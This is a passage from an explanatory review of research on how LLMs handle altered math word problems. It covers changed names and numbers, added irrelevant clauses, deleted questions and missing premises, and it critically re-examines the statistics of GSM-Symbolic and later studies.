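| Model | Originals | Variants, mean of 50 sets | Standard deviation between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 1.6 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 1.8 |
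| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 2.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 3.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 3.0 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 3.6 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that all models scored lower on the variants, but their figures show gains for o1-mini and both versions of Llama3-8b. Some of the figures look like copying errors. Five base models have exactly the same mean and standard deviation on the variants as their instruction-tuned versions. For example, Gemma-7b and Gemma-7b-it both have a mean of 25.6% and a standard deviation of 3.25, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. This gives Gemma-7b a drop of 24.4 points, the largest in the study. When Długosz and colleagues retested the model, it scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants.

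### Names, numbers and longer solutions

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the names and the numbers separately. When only the names changed, a model's original score was usually near the middle of its 50 new scores. New numbers lowered the average and widened the spread, and changing both lowered the average further. They found even the variation under new names worrying, since a pupil who understands a problem would not expect to fail it because a name changed.

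GSM-Symbolic then removed one clause from each problem, or added one or two. In one example, a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute costs $36. If the price falls to $0.50 after 10 minutes, the call costs $31. A further fall to $0.30 after 25 minutes lowers the cost to $24, and a 25% discount on bills above $10 lowers it to $18.

| Model | One clause fewer | Usual length | One clause more | Two clauses more |
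|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 90.2% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |

Most models lost accuracy as clauses were added to the problems, often at an increasing rate. GSM-Symbolic takes this as support for pattern matching, but a solver with a sound method that sometimes slips would also do worse on longer problems. If such a solver is equally likely to handle each added clause correctly, each one reduces its accuracy by the same factor. GPT-4o-mini fits this well, keeping 88% of its accuracy after the first added clause and 89% of the remainder after the second. Phi-3.5-mini keeps 79% and then 69%, which does not fit, though the second clause may be harder, like the conditional discount in the phone example.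 o1-preview lost no accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a claim about language models in general.

A training experiment gives the hypothesis somewhat better support. After training on 10,000 problems with one added clause, made from 50 separate templates, Phi-3.5 did slightly better on new problems with one added clause but worse on those with two. This is what one would expect if the model had learned a narrow pattern, but the result comes from one model and one training run.

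A further set, GSM-NoOp, adds irrelevant statements to the problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise from the GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp results that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

### How much the scores should vary

GSM-Symbolic also treats the spread in accuracy across the 50 sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9b's accuracy differs by more than 12 percentage points between its best and worst sets, although the problems differ only in names and numbers.

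Sampling would produce a gap of this size. Suppose a model has probability pᵢ of solving a random variant of template i. The standard deviation of its score on a set of 100 is then √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/100. At an average accuracy of 79.1%, this is 4.1 points if every template is equally hard, and less if some are easier than others. The measured standard deviation was 3.0 points. Among 50 scores with that standard deviation, the best and worst will typically be about 13 points apart.

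In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply to a similar critique by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem would solve every renamed version and someone who doesn't would solve none, so each pᵢ should be 0 or 1 and the spread should be close to zero. This standard is reasonable for changes of name, and Gemma2-9b does not meet it. Its failure shows that it is unreliable on some problems, but a model would fail whether it matched patterns or calculated unreliably.

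The two sides also disagree about how to test the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which treats the score on the original questions as exact. For Gemma2-9b, the mean of 50 sets has a standard error of 0.4 points, so a drop of 7.9 points looks highly significant. But the 87% on the originals comes from a single run over 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which adding variants can't reduce. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions and leave the choice of assumptions to the reader, a large concession for a paper with such a strong conclusion.

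### Why 50 variants are not 50 observations

A model that can solve the problem about toys will probably solve most versions of it. In the rerun by Długosz and colleagues, Gemma-2-27b-it got all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong for 56 of the 100 problems. For those problems, the last 50 versions add almost no information to the first. If the correlation between two variants of one template were 0.5, 5,000 answers would estimate a model's average accuracy only as precisely as 196 independent answers, because 5,000/(1 + 49 × 0.5) = 196. A significance test that treated the 5,000 answers as independent would produce far too many false positives.

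A mixed-effects logistic model deals with this by giving every template its own difficulty. For one language model, let p be the probability of a correct answer and let V be 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bV + uₜ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The constant a sets the general level, and b is the change for a variant. The random intercept uₜ has one value for each template t, shared by the original and its 50 variants, and these values are assumed to follow a normal distribution. Easier templates have a higher uₜ, so b reflects only differences between versions of the same problem.

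Raising e to the power b gives an odds ratio, where 1 means no change. For phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the odds ratio was 0.23. A problem that phi-2 would solve 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.23 gives 0.92 to 1, or a 48% chance of solving a variant. Differences in difficulty between templates change the odds even more. For phi-2, a template one standard deviation easier than average has about 12 times the average odds of being solved.

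Długosz and colleagues calculated p-values with a bootstrap. They sampled 100 templates with replacement from the original 100, kept each template's 51 answers together, and refitted the model. They repeated this 2,000 times and calculated the p-value as twice the share of estimates on the less common side of zero. Their first method, a single fit with a standard formula, gave a different significance result from the bootstrap for 14 of 132 estimates, so the significance of results close to the threshold depends on the method.

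### Eight significant drops before correction, one after

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, and in all eight it was a drop:

| Model | Originals | Variants | p | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.432 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.432 |
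| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.432 |
| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.443 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.588 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.588 |

To correct for running 20 tests, the Holm-Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. Only phi-2's result remains significant. The re-evaluation's abstract mentions the eight models but not the outcome of this correction, because Długosz and colleagues were mainly interested in how individual models fail.

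A simpler calculation gives nearly the same result. If an original problem is just one more version of its template, a model's score on the originals should usually fall within two standard deviations of its average on the 50 sets. With the rerun's figures, nine models fall outside that range. They are the eight in the table and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a p-value of 0.078. Phi-2's score on the originals is six standard deviations from its average, and no other model's is much more than three.

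The study is too small to show that the other 19 models are robust. With 100 originals and a noise level of about 3 points, a drop must reach roughly 6 points to be significant even without correction, and about 8 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The study would therefore usually miss a real drop of 5 points. All but one of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points. This suggests that something made the variants harder, but the models all answered the same 100 originals, so a single property of those problems could be responsible.

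The rerun's scores for individual models also differ from the first study's by as much as 22 points on the originals and 27 on the variants, though the average drop is about the same. Nobody has fully explained these differences. Długosz and colleagues think the developers may have updated the models, since Mirzadeh and colleagues did not record the exact versions. The duplicated figures probably explain some of the largest differences, including the 27-point one for Llama-3-8B.

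### Larger numbers in the variants

Larger numbers could make the variants harder for every model. Mirzadeh and colleagues widened the original number ranges slightly to get enough variants, but judged that the increase was not significant. Długosz and colleagues compared the integers in the original and variant problem texts with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.12 (p < 0.001), meaning that the share of integers at or below a certain value was 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

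This can matter even if models calculate almost perfectly, because small differences in accuracy per equation add up over a solution. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a problem takes four equations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, those rates would give scores of 95.7% and 93.4%, a drop of 2.3 points from calculation errors alone. The model's whole drop in the rerun was 3.4 points. But calculation errors can't explain the losses on problems with two added clauses. On those, 97.1% of the equations were correct, which would leave 84% of six-equation solutions free of calculation errors, yet the model scored 41.8%.

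To measure the effect of number size, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a digit load, which is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in figures. Nadia's original problem contains 6, 4 and 3, so its digit load is log₁₀(6 × 4 × 3) = 1.86, while the version with 8, 7 and 5 has 2.45. Multiplying any one number by 10 raises the digit load by 1. They then added digit load to the mixed-effects model, so that b would compare originals and variants with the same digit load.

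Under the usual prompt, larger numbers went with significantly lower accuracy in four of the eight models. One additional unit of digit load cut phi-2's odds of a correct answer by 24%. Allowing for number size also changed the estimated effect of being a variant:

| Model | Odds ratio for variants | Odds ratio allowing for digit load | Still significant before correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
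| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

The drop is no longer significant in four of the eight models, but number size accounts for only part of the drop in those four. On the logarithmic scale, it accounts for about half of the drop in Phi-3.5-mini, 40% in Mistral, and only about a fifth in gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it. The estimates for the two Gemma models changed little and lost significance because they were already close to the threshold. The measure of number size is also crude, since it ignores fractions, decimals and numbers written as words, and treats an addition the same as a long division. A better measure might account for more of the drop.

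### Letting a computer do the arithmetic

Taking the calculation away from the model separates calculation from method more directly. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the eight solved examples at the start of the prompt so that models would answer with a short Python function. For Nadia's problem, the function would store 8, 7 and 5 as named variables and combine them, and a computer would run it to get 51. They also wrote two prompts that kept the solutions in English. The simple one only rewords the solutions, while the structured one lists the given quantities and the quantity to find before each solution. Each kind of code prompt also came in these two forms.

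The table gives the drop from originals to variants in percentage points. A negative number means that the model did better on the variants.

| Model | Usual prompt | Simple text | Structured text | Simple code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 20.3 | 8.0 | 17.0 | −3.6 | 2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| gemma-2b | 7.0 | 10.1 | −2.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
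| gemma-2-9b | 7.9 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 6.9 | 4.3 | 0.3 | −3.9 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 | −7.1 | −0.9 |
| gemma-7b-it | 8.2 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 5.8 | −2.4 | 2.9 |

With either code prompt, number size no longer had a significant effect in any model. The structured version left no significant drop either. However, the team tested only the eight models that had shown significant drops under the usual prompt. This selection favours models whose drops were exaggerated by chance, and such drops tend to shrink in a second test, so some of the shrinkage would probably have occurred with any new prompt. For five of the eight, none of the alternative prompts, including the two in plain English, gave a significant drop.

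Phi-2 is the clearest case. Its drop in accuracy was too large to be chance, stayed large with structured text, and disappeared when a computer did the calculating. Długosz and colleagues conclude that its arithmetic is weak and its reasoning largely intact. This is probably the main explanation, but it is incomplete. Under the usual prompt, phi-2 also left many questions unanswered. In one published response, about a car hired for six hours with the first hour free, it went on doubling the hourly price past the fortieth hour. A calculator would not fix this failure to stop at the end of the problem.

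The other failure profiles are more speculative. The team attributes gemma-2b's drop to difficulty tracking which number belongs to which object, because the drop persisted with simple text and vanished with structured text. But when the prompt changed from simple to structured text, the score on the originals fell from 21% to 12%, while the score on the variants rose only from 10.9% to 14.5%. The drop vanished mostly because the model got worse at the originals, which one would not expect from a helpful layout.

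Długosz and colleagues can explain the drops in gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B only by patterns learned in training. Both models dropped significantly only with the usual prompt, and number size didn't account for it. These two models best fit the original hypothesis. But gemma-2-9b dropped 7.9 points with the usual prompt and 5.5 with the simple text, and that 2.4-point difference is well within the noise.

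Llama-3-8B had trouble with the answer format. It scored 55% on the original problems with the usual prompt, 21% with simple text and 16% with structured text, and it often returned nothing. The team compares this to dual-task interference in people, who do worse when doing two tasks at once. The model scored 48% and 49% with the code prompts, so unfamiliarity with the two text layouts may be a simpler explanation.

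Długosz and colleagues re-evaluated 20 open-weight models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all from the 2024 study, but left out that study's four OpenAI models. They also did not test the longer problems or GSM-NoOp, where Mirzadeh and colleagues reported the largest drops in accuracy, so their criticism applies only to changes of names and numbers.

### Calculation errors and errors of method

A wrong answer can come from a calculation error or an error of method. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 made both on the question about Valeria's toys. It first added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total from this sum, instead of the sum from the total, got −80, and responded that the problem was faulty. The second error would have led to a wrong answer even with correct arithmetic.

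Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, counted the two kinds of error on a much larger set of variants. They made templates from 250 GSM8K problems and generated 2,000 variants of each, 1,000 with numbers from 1 to 99 and 1,000 with numbers from 1 to 9,999. A second language model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, replaced the numbers in each solution with the template's variables. If the resulting formula matched the template's, the method was correct and the mistake was in the calculation. Otherwise they counted a reasoning error, even if the calculation was also wrong.

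Accuracy fell sharply in all six models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the best of them, scored 97.2% on the original problems, 88.8% with the smaller numbers and 52.1% with the larger ones. Averaged over the six models, the errors divide as follows:

| Numbers in the problem | Calculation errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% of solutions | 9.9% |
| 1 to 99 | 17.9% | 14.1% |
| 1 to 9,999 | 44.8% | 19.2% |

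About four-fifths of the added errors in both sets of variants are calculation errors. The rest suggest that larger numbers also make models more likely to use a wrong method, but the classifier may have mislabeled some of these errors. It produced a usable formula in about 90% of cases, and if it rewrote a correct method badly, the result would count as a reasoning error. If a tenth of the calculation errors were mislabeled this way, that would account for roughly half of the rise in reasoning errors on the larger numbers.

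Yang and colleagues consider the numbers from 1 to 99 similar in range to those in GSM8K, and conclude that models struggle even with familiar numbers. The comparison may be fair for single numbers, but the calculations are much harder. In one of the original problems, 5 kg of apples at $2 per kg and 3 packs of sugar, each $1 cheaper than a kilogram of apples, cost $13 in total. With 87 kg of apples at $71 per kg, 64 packs of sugar and a price difference of $18, the total is 87 × 71 + 64 × 53 = $9,569. The scores on the original problems may also be inflated, because all 250 come from GSM8K's training set, which many developers use to train their models.

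*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* raises the numbers in steps, using a benchmark called GSM-Ranges, and also finds that models make more logical errors as the numbers grow. It shows too that models that reliably calculate 36 × 6 on its own do significantly worse when the same multiplication is part of a story about apples. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested two models with bare questions such as "What is x plus y?", so the models' arithmetic probably looked better than it is inside a problem. Their check of Gemma2-9b-it's own equations does not have this weakness.

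If poor arithmetic causes the drop, training a model in arithmetic should make the drop smaller. In *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025) tested this with GPT2-Large, a small model from 2019. They trained one copy on about a million general instructions and another on the same instructions plus about 1.3 million computer-generated arithmetic problems. Both copies then answered the 100 original GSM-Symbolic problems and 50 variants of each with only the numbers changed.

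| Training | Originals | Variants | Drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 15.3% | 8.5% | 6.8 points | 44.4% |
| Instructions and arithmetic | 22.0% | 16.3% | 5.7 points | 25.9% |

Gangwar and colleagues cite the decrease in the relative drop, from 44.4% to 25.9%, as evidence of greater robustness. The model did improve on both kinds of problem, but the drop in points changed by only 1.1, or about one question in 100. Most of the improvement in the relative drop comes from the higher starting score.

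The experiment is also a weak test of the arithmetic explanation, because training on the added sums raised the model's calculation accuracy by only 3%. The team measured calculation separately by giving the model a correct solution up to the point where a result was due and checking whether it supplied the right number.

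## Added sentences that contain numbers, and problems with the question removed

In the GSM-Symbolic study, Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-NoOp by adding to each problem a clause that looks relevant but requires no operation. Accuracy dropped most on this set. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

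Added clauses that contain numbers lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o and from 80.7% to 18.0% for Phi-3-mini. These drops are far too large to be noise, but the models date from 2024, and the added clause is more clearly irrelevant in some problems than in others. One problem asks how much more 10 loaves at $9 cost than 10 muffins at $3 "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Their reading is at least understandable, because the donation is a condition inside the question.

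Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release GSM-NoOp, so outsiders can't count how many of its problems are ambiguous in this way. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, built their own version to find out where in a model the failure occurs. They copied internal states from one run of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct into another and measured how the output changed. The irrelevant clause caused errors in the layers that determine which operations to perform, before the model fills in the numbers. Some attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, pushed the model towards the wrong operations, and others pushed it away from them. Strengthening the second group corrected 51% of the failures, so the model often already had the components it needed to find the right operations.

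### Irrelevant sentences, with and without numbers

The kiwi clause could mislead a model because it adds a number or because it seems to belong to the story. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (November 2025), Sun, Dai and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of numbers by adding sentences unrelated to the problem, some with numbers and some without. For those without numbers, they used GPT-4 to help write 20 factual statements about subjects such as physics, history and daily life. For those with numbers, they took any sentence except the last from another GSM8K problem. They inserted one, two or three sentences at random points, then as many as the problem already had, and finally twice as many, which made two-thirds of the text irrelevant.

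The team tested four commercial models and nine open-weight models of about 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These are some of the results on GSM8K, in percent:

| Model | Original | One sentence, no numbers | One sentence, numbers | Highest level, no numbers | Highest level, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 96.1 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 94.0 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 67.3 |
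| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.9 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 71.6 | 57.2 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 81.3 | 75.9 | 71.3 | 70.0 | 32.1 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | 63.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 39.6 | 12.0 |

Adding one sentence without numbers lowered the scores of nine of the 13 models by less than 1.2 points. Adding one sentence with numbers lowered the scores of the commercial models by about 2 points and those of the open-weight models by 6 to 16. The largest drop, the 51.55 points reported in the abstract, was for gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from 2024, at the highest level. Under the same conditions, o3 lost 3.5 points.

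The four commercial models also answered problems from AIME 2025. At the highest level, o3 fell from 88.7% to 80.7% when the added sentences contained numbers and to 84.7% when they did not. The percentages fit 150 answers per condition, presumably from five runs over the 30 problems, so the two conditions differ by only six answers. Each of the four models got three to eight fewer answers right with numbers than without. Repeated runs over the same 30 problems are not independent, so these results only weakly support the contrast on GSM8K.

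Even on GSM8K, the two kinds of sentence differ in more than their numbers. A sentence from another word problem is easier to mistake for part of the story than a factual statement about chemistry. It mentions its own people and purchases, and often contains a "he" or "it" with nothing to refer to. In one published failure, the added sentence had no number. Rosie runs 10 miles per hour for 3 hours, and "after that, she runs 5 miles per hour". Researchers inserted "Jennie is helping at her mom's office" between these two statements and asked how far "she" can run in 7 hours. Gemini-2.5-Flash took "she" to be Jennie and answered 35 miles instead of 50. The insertion had changed what the text meant, so 50 was no longer the only sensible answer.

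Sun and colleagues' examples don't support their claim that irrelevant numbers cause most of the errors. The model calculates with a number from the added sentence in only two of the nine published failures, and in five others the added sentence plays no visible part. For example, o3 had to work out how many holidays Gene has taken, at four a year, from the age of 23 until now, when he is 34. The expected answer is 11 × 4 = 44. o3 counted both the first year and the last and answered 12 × 4 = 48, which it might also have done without the added sentence about something ringing. Nine examples are too few to establish how common each kind of error is, but they suggest that part of the measured drop has causes other than irrelevant numbers.

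*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) provides some evidence that extra numbers do little harm when a model can identify which facts belong together. The study surrounded a word problem with other complete word problems, repeated the target question at the end and told the model to answer only that question. Five open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters remained fairly accurate with moderate amounts of added text, but did worse when the other problems shared the target's topic and needed a different operation. Sentence order mattered much more, as shuffling the sentences within each problem lowered average accuracy from 89.5% to 76.3%, and mixing sentences from different problems lowered it to 55.1%. Random insertion keeps the original sentences in order but separates sentences that depend on each other, as in Rosie's case.

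A fairer test of the effect of numbers would insert the same sentence with and without its number. The illustration in the paper by Sun and colleagues is close to this, with "He runs 60 meters each sprint" in one version and "He keeps running to exercise" in the other, but the procedure they describe does not produce such pairs.

### When using an irrelevant number is a mistake

People usually mention a fact because it matters, and school problems rarely contain a number that the solution doesn't need. A model trained on thousands of such problems is therefore likely to use every number it is given. This explains why it subtracts the five small kiwis, but 185 is still wrong, because nothing in the problem suggests that small kiwis don't count.

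Other cases are harder to judge. In one problem, Toula buys pastries for $694. Sun and colleagues added "The tree will cost $90 to plant" at the beginning and kept the final question, "How much was the total cost?" Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered $784, adding the $90 for the tree. A shop assistant given this text would probably ask whether the tree was part of the order. If the model can't ask, including the tree is a defensible guess, and marking it wrong tests whether the model shares the benchmark's conventions as much as whether it can reason.

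If models use every number only because school problems usually require it, solved examples with irrelevant numbers should help. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution didn't use. Llama-3-8B did no better on GSM-NoOp, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Eight solved versions of the test problem without the clause didn't help the stronger models much either, although some weaker ones improved a lot. The convention that school problems use every number is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure, at least in small models from 2024.

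Sentences that mention a quantity and then cancel it are a clearer test of reading. *DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) used them as one of three kinds of distractor in Bangla word problems. In Nadia's bakery problem, such a sentence might be "She planned to buy 2 more bags but changed her mind". A model that adds the 2 bags has misread the text, whatever it assumes about school problems. Error rates on these problems ranged from 27% to 86%. Some of those errors would have occurred without the added sentence, since even the best model got 12% to 19% of the original problems wrong. Error rates were higher, at 46% to 94%, when the added sentence gave someone else's quantity of the same object.

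### Distractors and reasoning models

Reasoning models have usually lost less accuracy than ordinary ones. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (April 2025), Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher filled up to 90% of each model's available input with encyclopedia pages, financial statements and news. GPT-4o lost 62.5 points on GSM8K problems and o1-preview lost 3.6, which is 35 and two problems out of the 56 in each test. But the team drew a new random sample of problems for each test, and the prompt introduced the documents as context "you may find useful", which suggested that they were relevant. GPT-4o's losses also reflect the difficulty of handling very long inputs. With only a few irrelevant sentences added, as in the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o lost only 2 to 4 points.

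The broadest 2026 test of reasoning models is NoisyBench, by Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*. They added a random document, an unrelated chat history or a misleading text written for the particular question. These are the scores on AIME 2025, in percent:

| Model | No addition | Random document | Unrelated chat | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
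| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so Gemini-2.5-Pro and gpt-oss-120b lost about two problems at most. DeepSeek-R1 lost about ten with the misleading text, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost about seven with any addition. GPQA-Diamond, a larger set of graduate-level science questions, gives clearer evidence about the strongest models. Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 84.4% to between 69.8% and 72.0% on that set, so a long chain of thought did not make it immune to the added text.

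The abstract's "up to 80%" is much less useful because it describes the drop in the harmonic mean of 11 scores, which a single very low score can drag down. The figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and most of the drop is due to one tool-use score that fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The ordinary average of the same scores fell by about 45%.

Al Nazi and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 reasoning models. With distractors, Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped from 88.0% to 70.5% on one set of Bangla problems and from 81.1% to 66.9% on another. Ordinary models lost up to 41 points. Qwen3-8B also wrote nearly twice as much with distractors, averaging about 3,600 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a limit of 7,168. If the limit cut off some of its longer answers, the limit, rather than confusion, caused part of the drop. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as chains of thought grew longer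 in noisy settings. But harder questions also produce longer chains, so this doesn't prove that the longer reasoning caused the errors.

These 2026 studies tested only models released in 2025 or earlier. Distractors still harmed reasoning models of that generation, but the results don't show how much distractors affect reasoning models released in 2026.

### Answers to questions that nobody asked

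Sun and colleagues suspected memorisation because of how o3 used the added sentences. In a problem about Scottish castles, the added sentence described a payment plan of $1,100 plus nine instalments of $250, and o3 also calculated the plan's total price, $3,350. This total is an intermediate result in the problem the sentence came from. But a reader who had never seen that problem would probably calculate it too, because there is little else to do with those numbers.

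They then deleted the question from each GSM8K problem and kept the story. The models still gave the expected answer in 20% to 37% of cases:

| Model | With question | Without question | Share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 36.6% | 38% |
| o3 | 97.4% | 35.2% | 36% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 97.2% | 32.0% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% | 35.6% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.0% | 27.9% | 40% |
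| gemma-2-9b-it | 81.3% | 24.6% | 30% |
| gemma-2-2b-it | 63.5% | 20.2% | 32% |

The team interprets this as a sign of memorization and possible contamination, noting that the models followed the same steps as on the full problems. But the story often makes the missing question obvious. In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Almost anyone would calculate her daily income, (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. A model would therefore follow the same steps whether or not it had seen the problem before.

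The last column also fits this explanation. All 13 models reached between 30% and 40% of their normal accuracy, although they come from five developers and differ greatly in size. This would happen if roughly a third of the problems have an obvious question and each model solves those with about its normal accuracy. If the answers came mainly from memory, the share should vary more with each model's exposure to GSM8K. This evidence is not conclusive, because GSM8K has been public since 2021 and every developer may have trained on copies of it.

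The same effect appeared in much older systems. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (2021) found that solvers of that time reached reasonably high accuracy on stories without questions, and attributed this to shallow heuristics. *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (2023) likewise describes the effect as reliance on superficial patterns in the story. A heuristic such as "subtract what someone uses from what they have" can give the right answer to a problem the model has never seen, so using it isn't recall. The heuristic is still a weakness if the model applies it when the question is about something else.

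Some GSM8K problems could help show whether a model is recalling an answer or guessing. In one, Melanie sells a third of her vacuum cleaners at the first house, two more at the second and half of what is left at the third. The last sentence says she has five left and asks how many she started with. If that whole sentence is removed, the expected answer, 18, can't be calculated from the remaining text, so a model that gives it has very probably seen the problem before. Sun and colleagues don't score such cases separately.

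Like Math-RoB's deletions, this test needs problems newer than the models. Ideally, people would also try to guess each missing question. If they guess correctly about a third of the time, the models' scores need no special explanation. Changing the numbers would also help. If Janet's ducks lay 20 eggs instead of 16, a model that works out her income will answer $26, while one that remembers the original problem will answer $18.

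## Problems that lack a needed fact

Sun and colleagues deleted only the question from each problem. Other benchmarks instead delete a fact needed to answer the question, so the model should abstain. Three studies from 2025 found that models often answered such problems anyway, and two found that models trained to reason usually abstained less. Studies from May and September 2026 found that open-weight reasoning models still answer such problems, but that prompts and retraining can correct much of this behavior.

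### Making and checking an unsolvable problem

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define a missing-premise problem as one that had exactly one valid answer until a premise was removed. Nadia's problem qualifies once the bag size b is removed, because she has 4b − 3 rolls left, which is 5 if a bag holds two rolls and 9 if it holds three.

Deleting a number doesn't always make a problem unsolvable. If the text also mentioned that Nadia bought 24 rolls in all, the bag size would be redundant. Fan and colleagues therefore took GSM8K problems with two or three numerical conditions, deleted one condition at random and had people discard any problem that remained solvable, which left 582. They chose another 58 problems from MATH-500 by hand. Two easier sets need no real mathematics. One has 300 stories that each end with a question from a different story.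 For example, a story about Paco's cookies ends with a question about how many pencils "she" has. The other has 50 questions about the value of a formula with undefined letters, such as ln(a + b).

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) checked its problems more rigorously. Annotators solved each word problem and translated it into variables and equations, and a program confirmed that the equations gave the known answer. The team then withheld one value needed for the answer. The equations guarantee that the problem can be solved with this value but not without it.

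*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a much cruder deletion for its mathematics part. A program removed everything before the final question, which would reduce Nadia's problem to "How many rolls does she have left?"

Even when a deletion has been carefully checked, the remaining text can suggest an obvious but unsupported answer. In one GSM8K problem, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres 3 times a week. If the text said only that he runs 3 times a week and covers 60 metres each sprint, many readers would answer 180 metres without noticing that the number of sprints was missing. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) asked online participants whether questions were answerable and analysed the responses of 83. On mathematics questions from QuestBench, the participants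 recognised solvable problems more reliably than unsolvable ones. Expecting a model to abstain on every unsolvable problem therefore holds it to a stricter standard than most people would meet.

### Four outcomes instead of one accuracy

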